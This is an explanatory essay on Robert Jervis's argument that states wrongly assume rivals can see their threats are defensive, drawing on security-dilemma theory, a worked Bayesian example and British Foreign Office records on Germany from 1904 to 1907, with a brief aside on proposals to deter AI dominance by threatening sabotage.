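# Why states assume rivals can see that their threats are defensive

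## What a defensive threat is and why a rival may misread it

A defensive threat is a warning by which a state tries to keep what it already has. The state making the threat (the threatener) warns another state (the target) that it will suffer if it attacks the threatener or its ally, or crosses a stated line. Governments make such threats in speeches and diplomatic notes, and also by building weapons, stationing troops abroad and signing alliances. Threateners usually think these warnings are harmless to any state that heeds them, but targets often disagree.

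Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, spent much of his career studying that gap. In his article *Deterrence and Perception* (winter 1982–83), he observed that statesmen know how hard it is to read other governments' intentions, yet generally believe that their own are clear, especially when they have no wish to expand. Whether he was right is a narrower question than it looks, and explaining why requires a few older ideas.

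### The security dilemma

No government stands above states to enforce their promises to one another, so each looks after its own safety. A state that makes itself safer usually also becomes better able to hurt its neighbours, whereas a householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars. Jervis (1978) drew this contrast in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* to explain the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety leave another less safe.

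Between the world wars, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. Ramsay MacDonald, the British prime minister, told the Japanese that "Nobody wanted Japan to be insecure", and Jervis did not doubt him. But a fleet that could protect merchant ships across the world could also raid Japan's coast, cut off its trade and isolate its colonies. If Japan built warships in response, Britain, knowing that it had meant no harm, would see a new danger and build more. Both countries would end up poorer and more nervous, even though neither had planned a conquest or lied about its intentions.

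Misunderstanding can feed this process, but the process can also occur without it, because a target may fear a threatener whose current intentions it understands perfectly well. Even if Japanese officials had known exactly what MacDonald intended, they could not have known what his successors would intend, and leaders cannot bind their successors. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, argued more generally that a state certain of another's good intentions today must still consider that those intentions may change.

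How much a state fears a rival depends on how much harm it would suffer if it misjudged that rival. A state that could survive being cheated or surprised can wait and see. When American officials argued over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb ("the super"), opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to stay safe even if the Soviet Union pulled ahead. The programme's advocates answered: "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." People who believe that about a weapon will see almost any rival programme as a threat, whatever its purpose.

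### Two models and one disagreement

Scholars have drawn opposite conclusions from this about whether threats keep the peace. An MIT OpenCourseWare handout, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, compares the two views.

In the spiral model, one state punishes or threatens another, expecting it to behave better. The other state, angry or frightened, widens its aims or becomes more willing to fight for them. The first state decides that it was too mild and adds pressure, which hardens the other side further. Two states with small differences can reach the edge of war this way, so the model's advice is to conciliate.

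In the deterrence model, a state makes a concession in the hope of goodwill, but the rival concludes that its threats forced the concession and makes new demands. When the conceding state finally draws a line, the rival does not believe it, crosses the line and starts a war. On this model, a state should stand firm from the beginning. According to the handout, either firmness or concessions would work in some disputes, and neither would work in others. The choice is critical when one would help and the other would make things worse.

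Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, called the spiral the World War I model and its opposite the World War II model, but warned that neither war fits its label very well. Governments may have judged one another's intentions fairly accurately before 1914. War with Hitler would have come even if all governments had read one another correctly, because both sides preferred fighting to the concessions that peace required.

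During the Cold War, supporters of the two models formed opposing camps. The psychologist Charles Osgood and the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, among others, described Soviet–American hostility as a spiral of misperception, which proponents of deterrence thought naive. Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, argued that the two sides disagreed mostly about the Soviet Union, rather than about morals or methods, as other observers believed. The spiral theorists assumed that it was basically satisfied and behaved aggressively because it feared the West, though Jervis complained that they gave little or no evidence for this. Their opponents assumed that it wanted more than it had. Each side's advice on threats follows almost automatically from its assumption, so a government cannot use either model to decide whether to threaten a particular rival without first knowing something about that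 rival.

A cycle of threats and counter-threats does not show whether two states' aims really conflict. Tension between the United States and Japan rose throughout the 1930s and ended in the attack on Pearl Harbor, and both sides often misperceived each other. Jervis nonetheless refused to call it a spiral in the spiral model's sense. Japan would rather risk defeat than give up its dominance of China, and the United States would rather fight than accept that dominance, so the escalation mostly revealed an existing conflict.

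Jervis's own later verdict on the Cold War was similarly mixed. In 2001, with some of the Soviet archives open, he concluded that the root of the conflict was at best a clash of social systems, and that Soviet leaders did want and expect more than they had, though no serious plan for an unprovoked attack on Western Europe had turned up. But he found that both governments acted mainly from fear of falling behind in the nuclear arms competition after the mid-1960s. Spiral theorists were therefore roughly right about that competition, though wrong about much of the rest of the conflict.

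### Threat and assurance

A deterrent threat must also assure the target that it will not be harmed if it holds back, but speakers often leave this assurance unsaid. Thomas Schelling, the American economist who worked out much of the theory of deterrence, pointed out in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, that "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener also hears "And if you stop I won't." Without that assurance, the target expects harm either way and has no reason to hold back. Schelling admitted that he learned this at home, when he would hint at his anger to keep one child in line and another would remark that "Daddy's mad already."

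The failure is more serious between armed states. Schelling wrote that an adversary that expects an attack in any case has a stronger incentive to do what the threat forbids, and to do it sooner. Making the punishment bigger or more certain does not help, and may hurt, because it also makes the expected attack look worse.

Deterrence has the advantage that the threatener can announce its line, or lay its minefield, and leave the next move to the opponent. Each year that the opponent stays back and nobody shoots, the threatener's assurance that it will not attack becomes more credible. Schelling contrasted this with compellence, his term for a threat meant to make an opponent do something, such as withdraw. In compellence, the threatener has to move first and persuade the target that retreating one mile will not bring a demand for a second, which is much harder to demonstrate in advance.

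A preventive attack, made to stop a rival from gaining a capability later, comes with no such assurance. It differs from a preemptive attack, which a state launches because it expects the enemy to strike first. Van Evera's teaching notes, *Military Power and the Causes of War*, give Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt as an example of preemption. Germany faced both pressures in 1914. Its leaders saw an advantage in striking early in the crisis, but they also believed that time was against them and that a quick victory would soon be out of reach. Jervis thought this belief might have produced a preventive war even without the pressure to strike first. If so, restraint by Germany's neighbours in July 1914 would not have saved them, because Germany feared what would happen some years later.

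Some threats fall between deterrence and prevention. Suppose a state announces that it will bomb a rival's factories if the rival starts to build a certain weapon. This has the form of deterrence, since the rival decides whether the bombs fall. But the rival may want the weapon for its own protection, and giving it up would leave the rival permanently weaker. Threateners tend to underrate this loss. Jervis argued that the United States did so in 1941, when it supposed that Japan was choosing between war and a tolerable status quo, while Japan's leaders saw the alternative to war as a drastic erosion of the position they had built up. A target that sees its choice this way may believe that it will not be attacked if it complies and still find that assurance worthless.

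### Where the mistake can lie

When a state makes a threat it considers defensive and the target responds with hostility, the state may have misjudged its own aims, the target's aims, or how well the target could see the state's aims. Each mistake calls for a different remedy.

A government can be honestly wrong about its own aims. The MIT handout mentions aggressors, modeled on Kaiser Wilhelm's Germany, that do not know they are aggressors and forget each act of aggression as soon as it is over. Jervis noted in 1968 that even an honest and self-aware government may not know how it would behave in circumstances it has not yet met. Defensive motives can also produce offensive conduct. Jervis wrote that fear led the United States to seek gains during the Cold War, and that its use of the openings that arose was indistinguishable in its effect from expansionism. A target alarmed by such conduct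 is mostly reading it correctly.

The spiral and deterrence camps accused each other of misjudging the target's aims. A state can overestimate or underestimate the target's hostility, and either mistake can lead to war. Jervis judged in 1988 that states overestimate hostility more often, but the appeasers of the 1930s made the opposite mistake when they completely misread Hitler.

The remaining mistake is to assume that the target can see that a threat is defensive. A threatener may truly want only to be left alone, and may even judge the target's aims correctly, yet still be wrong about this. Jervis made this tendency the twelfth of his 1968 hypotheses. The target usually can't see private evidence of peaceful aims. The historian Robert Seton-Watson thought that Benjamin Disraeli's cabinet, which greatly exaggerated Russian ambitions in the Eastern crisis of the 1870s, would have calmed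 down if it could have read the tsar's telegrams to his ambassador in London. Jervis added that if such access were possible, the tsar could use it to deceive, so the telegrams would prove nothing.

To show that a state wrongly assumed its rival could see that its threat was defensive, one has to know what the state wanted, what the rival thought it wanted, and what the state believed the rival thought. The last is the hardest to establish and the easiest to overlook. A government that alarms its rival has not necessarily misjudged anything, since, as Schelling observed, a state may keep an enemy guessing on purpose to make it more anxious. The rival's fear does not prove that it misread the threat either, because it may understand the current government's intentions and worry about those of the next one.

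Relations between the United States and China today have all these complications. In *Security Dilemma Sensibility And China*, Van Jackson, a former Pentagon official, doubts whether either country's intentions are defensive. He still thinks it reasonable to say that neither wants to launch a nuclear first strike and that their nuclear postures nonetheless keep both in a security dilemma. He recommends what the scholars Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler named "security dilemma sensibility", a habit of mind that includes asking how one's own actions contribute to the other side's fear. A government has no reason to ask this if it is sure its rival can see its intentions.

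The question matters for artificial intelligence because some Western strategists now propose that rival powers deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects behind it. The scheme was published in 2025 as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and its proponents call it stabilizing. Whether they are right depends partly on whether the target can tell such a threat from preparation for an attack that will come whatever the target does.

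It is hard to tell how often states wrongly assume that rivals can see their threats are defensive. Jervis argued in 2001 that behaviour alone rarely shows why a state acted, because the same hostile act can come from fear or from hope of gain. Diplomatic records are more useful because they sometimes preserve what leaders privately told one another about how a rival would take their moves. But leaders sometimes write for effect, and a state's intentions may remain unclear even when every file is open. Historians also study conflicts more than quiet relationships, so the record probably overrepresents failures of understanding.

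Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of unknown intentions because the experimenter can ask one person what he meant, ask another what she understood, and measure how far the first overrated his own clarity. But findings about individuals may not hold for cabinets and general staffs, and Jervis faulted the spiral theorists of the 1960s for forgetting that states are not individuals. Survey experiments with American and Chinese respondents are a little closer to politics, because researchers can change one feature of an imagined military move and see how reactions to it change, though the respondents command nothing. The history of cyber intrusions shows how real governments have reacted to finding a rival inside their networks, which is about the closest precedent for a threat to sabotage an AI project. Chinese writing about American talk of such sabotage is the most directly relevant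 evidence, but it is public, and a writer who wants to discourage a threat has reason to sound alarmed by it.

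## Jervis's argument that states overrate how clearly their intentions show

Herbert Butterfield, a Cambridge historian, described this mistake before Jervis did, in *History and Human Relations* (1951). Hall (2002), in *History, Christianity and diplomacy*, portrays him as a diplomatic historian by training who worked extensively on relations between states from the late 1940s. Butterfield wrote of "Hobbesian fear", after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people without a common ruler live in dread of one another. You may feel your own fear of another party vividly, he wrote, yet be unable to share the other man's "counter-fear" or see why he is nervous. You know that you mean him no harm and want only guarantees of your own safety, but you keep forgetting that he can't see inside your mind, and so "can never have the same assurance of your intentions that you have". Jervis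 quoted the passage in a footnote to his 1968 article.

Butterfield described how each side has evidence about itself that the other lacks, and how each forgets that the other lacks it. The difference in evidence is unavoidable, but a government could in principle learn to keep it in mind.

Butterfield doubted that governments would. In a lecture published as *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* (1950), he said that people in the middle of a fight see only the enemy's sins, while historians long afterwards often find two parties, each half in the right, whom a terrible predicament had set against each other. The political scientist John Herz, who coined the term "security dilemma" at about the same time, was more hopeful. According to *'To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008), an article on his thought, Herz believed adversaries could come to see each other's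 hostile behaviour as a defensive response to their own. He later lost much of his confidence that the United States could act on this insight.

Jervis was closer to Herz. He described what statesmen tend to do and allowed that they could do better. In his 1982–83 article, he remarked that one would expect every government to have an office for reconstructing how the other side sees the world, and every policy paper to discuss how each option would look to the relevant audiences. He mentioned one such British effort in the Second World War, which had some success.

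### Why a government thinks its aims are plain

Jervis's twelfth hypothesis is that actors who do not try to conceal their intentions tend to assume that others perceive those intentions accurately. He added that they rarely suspect that others may be reacting to a much less favourable image of them. Psychologists later found a similar tendency in individuals and named it the illusion of transparency.

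The condition about concealment matters because a government planning a surprise attack has to think hard about what its rival can see, while a government with no such plan has less reason to. Yet harmless governments keep secrets too. Booth and Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, point out that governments normally try hard to hide much of what they say and do. A defence ministry can keep its war plans secret and still believe that its general purpose is obvious, while the rival mostly notices the secrecy.

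Jervis's sixth hypothesis is that people who spend a long time on a plan tend to think its intended message will be clear to the receiver. They know which pattern in their actions matters and overlook that an outsider doesn't. Jervis took his example from George Quester's study of bombing in the first eighteen months of the Second World War. Germany, and to a lesser extent Britain, wanted to keep limits on what its aircraft attacked. Each side knew its own limits and its reasons for any apparent exception, such as the German attack on Rotterdam, and wrongly thought these were equally clear to the other. Neither could bomb as accurately as it believed, so even a raid meant to respect the limits might not have looked that way to the people being bombed.

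Receivers can also misread a message because they are worried about something else. Jervis illustrated this, his hypothesis 5, with a warning that Washington sent on 27 November 1941 to General Short, the army commander in Hawaii, telling him to expect "hostile action" at any moment. Washington meant an attack from outside, but Short was mainly concerned about sabotage and thought the warning referred to that. Officials in Washington did not realise how far that concern dominated at Pearl Harbor. They also wrongly believed that Short had received the intercepted Japanese diplomatic messages that made a surprise attack look distinctly possible. Short misunderstood the warning even though he and his superiors served the same government and had every reason to understand each other.

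Secrecy within each government makes it harder for rivals to understand each other's messages. American officials who knew about the U-2 spy flights over the Soviet Union could make better sense of some Soviet statements than colleagues who did not. But Jervis noted that the officials who knew may sometimes have misread a message by wrongly assuming that the Soviet official who sent it also knew about the flights.

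Pride can also keep a state from understanding how a rival sees its policy, because the state may have to consider a picture of itself that it dislikes. Jervis cited the historian Raymond Sontag, who thought that Anglo-German relations worsened before 1914 partly because the British disliked thinking of themselves as selfish and the Germans disliked thinking of themselves as aggressive. Thomas Sanderson, a retired head of the Foreign Office, described how the British Empire might look to foreigners, but he persuaded few of his countrymen. Course notes on spirals from MIT OpenCourseWare advise states to be honest about how they have treated others, since a government that has forgotten what it did to a neighbour will be puzzled by the neighbour's fear.

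Allies and bystanders can misread a state too. In 1907–08, President Theodore Roosevelt played up American tension with Japan, expecting Britain to help by restraining the Japanese. According to Jervis, the British decided instead that Washington needed a warning. Charles Hardinge, the senior official at the Foreign Office, thought it lucky that the president had "such cool-headed people as the Japanese to deal with".

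Overconfidence about one's own clarity can make a threat too weak as well as too frightening. When Hitler invaded Poland, he thought the British and French would declare war over it, but he doubted they would keep fighting after the Poles were beaten. Many Japanese leaders in 1941 thought that the United States would fight a limited war and then settle. Jervis argued that British and American statesmen knew their own outlooks so well that they assumed others did too, so they did not see that they had to convince their adversaries that they would keep fighting after early defeats. Churchill, who understood the problem better, told a German diplomat in 1938 that a war, once started, would be fought to the bitter end.

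### How the rival's behaviour looks

Overrating their own clarity would do less harm if states read one another charitably, but Jervis thought they usually do not. His eighth hypothesis is that decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile than they are. He reasoned that some officials consider suspicion their duty, and that leaders often feel they are playing safe when they treat a doubtful case as hostile. His remaining reason, which is close to hypothesis 12, is that people who do not see themselves as a threat find it hard to believe that anyone else does, so they need some other explanation when a neighbour acts warily.

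Professional training may increase suspicion without improving judgment. Jervis described an experiment by the psychologists Hans Toch and Richard Schulte, who showed ambiguous pictures to students in police training. The advanced students saw violence in them more often than the beginners did, though Jervis stressed that nobody could say which group saw the pictures accurately. He suspected that training had a similar effect on career diplomats, who learn about many aggressors that nobody recognised until very late. He wrote that diplomats often mistake a state that is content with what it has for an aggressor, but rarely make the opposite error.

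Hypothesis 9 is that actors see the behaviour of others as more centralized, disciplined and coordinated than it is. Officials know about the quarrels and botched orders inside their own government, but they see only what a rival government ends up doing. In the late 1880s, Washington and Berlin were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume that both sides' agents were following instructions, so each believed that its own policy was friendly and that the other was reading hostility into it. Similarly, a state making a threat may discount the wilder remarks of its own generals and legislators, while the target treats them as part of the plan.

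States also tend to misjudge why a rival acts. Jervis's eleventh hypothesis is that actors overestimate their own influence when others do what they want, and attribute unwelcome behaviour to forces inside the other side. When the new Bolshevik government changed its position after American representatives protested, the representatives thought they were largely responsible. When the behaviour is harmful, the injured side tends to believe the harm was intended. Jervis thought the motive people most often miss in these cases is the other side's fear of them.

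In his 1988 article, Jervis wrote that decision-makers surprised by a rival's unwelcome behaviour usually conclude that they misread its motives rather than the situation it faced. He thought it worth exploring whether misreading the situation was the more common mistake. A threatened state's situation includes the state threatening it, and that is the part the threatening state is worst placed to see.

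### When the rival arms in response

The mistake becomes dangerous when the target responds. Jervis remarked that hypothesis 12 often compounds the failure to notice fear. Suppose State A threatens State B to protect itself, and B responds by building weapons. A believes B knows A is harmless, so it rules out fear as B's motive and concludes that B wants something A has. The more certain A is of its own innocence, the more strongly B's weapons seem to support that conclusion.

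A's reasoning is valid, but it starts from the false premise that B was not afraid. Since B's reaction seems to A to show that B is dangerous, A sees no reason to reconsider its threat and good reason to add to it. B may then reason the same way if it thinks its own weapons are obviously a precaution.

Jervis developed the argument in his 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. According to the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki, a study aid for students at an American air force graduate school, the book's spiral model holds that a state may take a rival's arms purchases as a sign of aggressiveness without applying the same reasoning to its own.

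Jervis's late essay *Psychology and Security* applies this argument to Iran and North Korea. Jervis argued that if conciliation and security guarantees could end such a government's nuclear programme, then sanctions and threats are likely to increase its drive for the weapons, because it will take them as signs that the United States is indeed a menace. He expected that if these disputes did not end well, people would argue about why for years, as they still argue about the origins of the First World War.

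### An illustration with numbers

The numbers below are invented to show how the argument works. Suppose the target thinks there is a 40% chance that the threatener is aggressive and a 60% chance that it is defensive. The threatener then warns that it will strike if the target crosses a certain line. What the target should conclude depends on how likely each kind of state was to give that warning. Suppose a defensive state would give it with probability 0.8 and an aggressive state, which also wants its rivals to keep their distance, with probability 0.9. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the chance that the threatener is aggressive becomes

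(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.36 / 0.84, or about 43%.

The target has learned almost nothing, and the little it has learned counts against the threatener.

The threatener expected its warning to lower the target's estimate of the chance that it is aggressive. It wrote the warning to show that it only wants to keep what it has, and it thinks an aggressive state would seldom give such a warning, perhaps with probability 0.3. If the target agreed, its estimate would drop to 20%. Both states use the same formula but disagree about how often an aggressor would make a threat that sounds defensive.

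According to Jervis's fourteenth hypothesis, people tend to overlook that evidence consistent with their own theory may also be consistent with others. In 1940 the British and Norwegians detected German ships moving toward Norway and thought they were trying to break through the blockade into the Atlantic. The ships' early course fitted that theory and an invasion of Norway equally well. Many military preparations are just as ambiguous. Booth and Wheeler give the example of the missile defences that George W. Bush's administration justified as protection against a limited attack by states such as Iran and North Korea. Critics replied that the same defences could one day be combined with American nuclear missiles in a disarming first strike.

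In the example, the target now builds weapons, and the threatener has to decide what this means. Suppose the threatener had given a 30% chance that the target was aggressive, and thinks an aggressive target would build with 80% probability. If it is sure the target knows it is harmless, it will see little reason for a peaceful target to build, and might put that probability at 10%. Seeing the target build then raises its estimate that the target is aggressive from 30% to 77%. But if the threatener realised how its warning had looked, it might put the probability that a peaceful target would build at 70%, and the same behaviour would raise its estimate only to 33%.

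The warning failed to reassure because both kinds of state would readily give it. To learn more, the target needs a costly signal, which is an act that a state with hostile aims would be unlikely to take. A state might withdraw the forces that it would need for an invasion. This costs relatively little to a state that has no invasion in mind, and a great deal to one that does. Suppose a defensive state would take such a step with probability 0.6 and an aggressive state with probability 0.1. A target that starts at 40% and sees the withdrawal should lower its estimate to

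(0.4 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.04 / 0.40, or 10%.

If the target was watching for a withdrawal and none came, its estimate should rise to 60%.

Withdrawing forces as a costly signal leaves even a defensive state weaker if the target does attack, so the state will do it only if it thinks the target needs convincing. A government that believes its intentions are already visible has no reason to take that risk. The error Jervis described therefore also discourages the step that would do most to correct the target's view.

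### Whether the distrust is a mistake

Rationalists in this debate explain conflict between states as the result of sound reasoning under uncertainty, without appealing to psychological error. On this view, the target in the example made no mistake, because it began unsure, received weak evidence and adjusted its estimate by the right amount. Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd, American theorists of the security dilemma, have taken this approach. Booth and Wheeler, citing them, say that defensively motivated states cannot "signal type". However peaceful a state believes itself to be, it can never fully communicate this, because others know that the worst is possible.

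The claim that states cannot show their intentions is true only if showing them means establishing them with certainty. If a signal cuts the target's estimate that the sender is aggressive from 40% to 10%, the target has learned a good deal. The political scientist James Fearon says that Kydd and Branislav Slantchev, who also models arming and war, mainly study whether and how a state's decisions to arm signal its private information about its costs for war or its appetite for territory. On this account, how clearly a state's intentions show depends partly on what it does, and it may have good reasons to leave them unclear.

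Jervis conceded much of this from the beginning. He warned against being too quick to call a wrong judgment about another state a cognitive distortion, since the evidence almost always allows several readings. A nearby golf ball and a more distant basketball can make the same pattern on the retina, so an observer using one eye can't tell them apart, and nobody would call the wrong guess a distortion. Charles Osgood had thought it irrational for Westerners to distrust whatever the Soviets praised. Jervis answered that it is logical for someone who believes the Russians are aggressive to suspect their moves. He also didn't think that Churchill, who was right about Hitler, had treated the evidence more open-mindedly than Chamberlain, who was wrong.

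A target can also be reasonable and still turn out to be wrong. Jervis pointed out in 1988 that if someone thinks an event will happen nine times out of ten, one occasion when it doesn't happen does not prove the estimate wrong. If historians later establish that the threatener in the example was defensive, the target's 43% estimate will still have been sensible.

Suspicion can be prudent even when it is probably mistaken. Jervis added this caution to hypothesis 8, writing that decision-makers who exaggerate hostility would not necessarily serve their own values by correcting for it. They have to weigh the harm of an unnecessary arms race, times its probability, against the harm of wrongly believing a state to be friendly, times the probability of that. If trusting an aggressor would do ten times as much harm as arming against a peaceful neighbour, it makes sense to arm whenever the chance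 of aggression exceeds one in eleven, or about 9%. In the example, the target still put that chance at 10% after the costly signal, so a threatener could do everything that theory recommends and still find its rival arming. Barry Posen, whom Booth and Wheeler quote, expressed the general attitude when he wrote that states "must assume the worst because the worst is possible".

This calculation, however, assumes that arming has no effect on whether the neighbour stays peaceful. If weapons built as a precaution frighten the neighbour into hostility, misplaced suspicion does more harm than the arms race alone and may bring on the danger the weapons were meant to guard against. A government that makes the error Jervis described, thinking everyone can see its weapons are defensive, will overlook this harm even when it is trying to be prudent.

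The rationalist reply mostly defends the target, whereas hypothesis 12 is about what the threatener believes the target believes. A threatener that reasoned perfectly would know that the target's estimate started at 40% and that the warning was ambiguous. It would expect the estimate to end near 43%, would not be surprised by new weapons, and would have decided beforehand whether reassuring the target was worthwhile.

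A milder version of the spiral can occur even when the threatener is unsure whether the target knows it to be harmless. If it thinks both possibilities equally likely, it expects a peaceful target to build weapons with probability 0.4, halfway between 0.1 and 0.7. On seeing the weapons, it raises its estimate of the probability that the target is aggressive from 30% to 46%. That increase needs no psychological explanation. Jervis's claim explains the case in which the threatener is certain that the target can see its intentions, and its estimate rises to 77%.

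A target's hostile response to a threat therefore can't show which account is right, since both predict it. Evidence about the threatener is more informative, such as whether its leaders were surprised by the response, whether they had asked beforehand how the threat would look, and whether they took the response as proof of bad intentions. In 1968 Jervis had little evidence of this kind. He called his article a research note and supported hypothesis 12 with Butterfield's reflections, Sontag's judgment about Britain and Germany, and the case of Sanderson. In 1982 he wrote that it is hard to find even a mild international conflict in which both sides fully grasp the other's views. This was an impression he had formed from reading a great many cases, without counting them.

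## Historical cases from diplomatic records, 1907 to 1983

The British Foreign Office left unusually good evidence of the kind Jervis needed. In 1906 and 1907 its officials debated in writing what Germany could see of British intentions, and commented in the margins of one another's arguments. They were writing for colleagues, so they had less reason than a minister making a speech to make Britain look innocent.

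### Britain, France and Germany, 1904–1907

The argument concerned an agreement that Britain and France had signed on 8 April 1904. The agreement settled several old quarrels between them and committed Britain to give France diplomatic support in Morocco. Four days later the German chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, told the Reichstag that Germany had no reason to think the agreement was aimed at any particular power, or to fear for its interests in Morocco.

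A year later, after Japan had beaten France's ally Russia, Germany reversed itself. The emperor visited Tangier, Berlin put heavy pressure on France, and the French foreign minister, Théophile Delcassé, fell from office. The British government then warned Germany that the British public would almost certainly demand intervention if Germany forced a quarrel on France over Morocco. A conference at Algeciras in Spain ended the crisis in 1906, with Britain backing France.

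British officials thought the agreement with France was plainly harmless. The most emphatic was Eyre Crowe, a Foreign Office official, who wrote *Memorandum on the Present State of British Relations with France and Germany* (1907) for the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey. Crowe argued that France had not turned to Britain to replace a beaten ally, because the two governments had begun talking in the early summer of 1903, when few people expected Russia to be defeated. He also argued that the Franco-Russian alliance was defensive, and that adding so peace-loving a nation as England could not make it offensive. The opposite view, he wrote, "cannot have been the honest belief of any competent student of contemporary history". His colleagues would have accepted without proof that England loved peace, but a German reader had no reason to.

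Crowe's colleague William Tyrrell was more careful. *The transformation of the Foreign Office 1900-1907* (Corp, 1976), a doctoral thesis that reproduces many of these papers, includes a note Tyrrell wrote in March 1906. The writer Lucien Wolf had claimed in the *Pall Mall Gazette* that a few strokes of the pen would have settled everything if London and Paris had communicated the agreement to Berlin. Tyrrell thought instead that the Germans had been astonished that France and England could settle their differences so easily, and had read more into the agreement than it contained. He believed nothing London told them would have removed the suspicion, so they had to investigate for themselves. Now that they had done so, he hoped they would see that the agreement was "as innocent as it looks".

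Tyrrell therefore knew that the Germans had misread British aims, which makes him a partial exception to Jervis's twelfth hypothesis. He may have been wrong to suppose that the crisis had corrected their view. Germany learned from its investigation that Britain might fight on France's side. Crowe admitted nine months later that the agreement had changed. It had begun as a settlement of particular disputes, but by the end of the Algeciras conference it contained an element of common resistance that was tending towards active co-operation against a third power. He blamed this entirely on Germany's attempt to break the agreement up. Even if he was right about the cause, Germans who saw the agreement in 1907 as a combination against their country were no longer mistaken.

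### What the Germans saw

The evidence on the German side is thinner, and much of it comes from British sources. On New Year's Day 1906 Heinrich von Tschirschky, who soon became German foreign secretary, told the British consul-general in Hamburg that Germany would always try to frustrate a coalition of two states that might damage its interests and prestige, even before the coalition had produced any results. He was describing a policy and did not say he thought Britain meant to attack. Sir Frank Lascelles, a former British ambassador in Berlin, later told the newspaper editor C. P. Scott that the Germans had taken the agreement to be directed against them. According to Scott's diary for November 1911, which Corp quotes, Lascelles had "great difficulty in persuading them to the contrary", although his instructions were that it had no hostile purpose.

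Other Germans expected Britain to destroy their navy before it became dangerous, since Germany's overseas trade and colonies had grown much faster than its fleet. Their precedent was 1807, when the British attacked Copenhagen and seized the Danish fleet to keep it from the French. A foreign envoy in Berlin reported in October 1905 that many Germans believed England was either looking for allies for an attack on Germany or trying to stir up a continental war from which it would profit. The envoy also wondered whether the people in England who said they feared a German attack were sincere. A writer hostile to Britain later printed this report, so it may not be representative.

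British officials had the same doubt about the Germans. Crowe thought Berlin had used its interests in Morocco as a pretext. In his account, the German government was "thoroughly alarmed at the mere disappearance of all causes of friction" between Britain and France, because Germany's predominance had long depended on keeping other powers at odds. Tyrrell worked in the same office and had seen many of the same reports, but in his account the Germans had mistaken a friendly settlement for a plot.

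Bülow's Reichstag speech caused a further disagreement. Crowe treated it as proof that nobody in Berlin had seen any menace in the agreement at the time, so the later protests must have been a pretext. Sir Thomas Sanderson, permanent under-secretary at the Foreign Office until early 1906, thought Bülow had been inviting Britain and France to discuss the agreement with Germany whenever it was likely to affect German interests. A third official, Louis Mallet, disagreed with Sanderson, pointing out that Bülow later excused his change of tone by telling the Reichstag that circumstances govern a politician's language. If Mallet was right, the speech is weak evidence of what the Germans had thought in 1904, and Crowe should not have relied on it either.

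Some Germans mistook the agreement for a hostile combination, while the officials who directed the Moroccan policy made the opposite mistake of thinking Britain too timid to act on it. Friedrich von Holstein, a senior figure in the German foreign ministry, and Bülow had practically staked their reputations, Crowe wrote, on the prediction that a British government, if bullied enough, would never stand by France. During the Algeciras conference German delegates were still urging the British representative to join them against the French. London's 1905 warning had been too weak to persuade the officials it was meant for.

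### Crowe's memorandum and Sanderson's reply

Crowe's main question in the memorandum was what Germany wanted, and he offered two answers. Germany might be deliberately seeking domination of Europe and supremacy at sea, or it might merely be extending its trade and influence wherever it peacefully could, with no clear idea of where this would lead. He thought a British government did not have to decide which was right, because the second policy could turn into the first at any time, and a Germany that drifted into supremacy would be as dangerous as one that had planned it. He therefore recommended that Britain stay polite, stop making concessions without getting something in return, and resist at the first sign that British or allied interests were suffering.

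Crowe reasoned carefully about a rival whose intentions were hidden, and he recognised that they might change. He warned that German professions of goodwill might be false, or "honestly given but incapable of" being kept. He said that a state does not as a rule announce its designs on its neighbours, so silence about them proves nothing. Yet he also wrote that "England seeks no quarrels, and will never give Germany cause for legitimate offence", an assurance that a German official would have had to disregard under Crowe's own rules of evidence.

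In his 1907 memorandum, Eyre Crowe traced Prussia's growth from a small margraviate through the seizure of Silesia, the partitions of Poland and the wars of 1864 to 1871, and saw modern German policy as a continuation. Jervis points out that for at least ten years after 1871 most European statesmen suspected Bismarck of planning new conquests, when he mainly wanted to keep what he had. They suspected him because his manoeuvres to preserve the peace looked much like the earlier ones that had prepared for war. Crowe's argument from history could also have been made against Britain, which had acquired more territory than Germany over the same years.

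Crowe recognised that a state supreme at sea is in effect the neighbour of every country with a coast, and that it would naturally inspire "universal jealousy and fear". He thought Britain escaped this because it protected the independence of smaller nations and allowed free trade, so that other countries, if they could not rule the sea themselves, would rather England did than anyone else. He may have been right about some of them, but he offered no evidence that Germany, which was building a fleet and looking for colonies, felt this way.

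He also did not think Britain's goodwill would be obvious to Germany. He wanted the government to declare, as openly and with as much authority as possible, that it would not obstruct Germany's peaceful expansion or its shipbuilding, and to make equally clear that this attitude would end if Germany injured British or allied interests. Schelling later argued that a deterrent threat needs a similar combination of warning and assurance. He warned that trying to dictate the size of the German navy would only encourage the Germans to build more. But he combined his assurance with a plan to build two British ships for every German one, which he expected to convince Germany that competing was hopeless. He did not discuss whether this plan might also convince the Germans that the British meant to keep them at their mercy.

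Charles Hardinge sent a copy to Sanderson, his retired predecessor, because he thought it would interest him. Sanderson replied on 21 February 1907 with a long set of observations, and Hardinge told Grey, with some surprise, that Sanderson had "taken up the cudgels for Germany".

Sanderson objected that Crowe had made German policy look like an "unchequered record of black deeds". He wrote that the German government's restlessness and scheming were not surprising, because the German Empire was only thirty-five years old and had powerful, discontented neighbours to the east and west. He considered Germany's sins of acquisition since 1871 light beside Britain's. To an outsider, he added, a country that hopes to gain from every change in the world does not look much worse than one that sees a menace in every change and demands compensation. He imagined a foreigner reading the British press and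 seeing the British Empire as "some huge giant sprawling over the globe, with gouty fingers and toes", which screamed whenever anybody came near.

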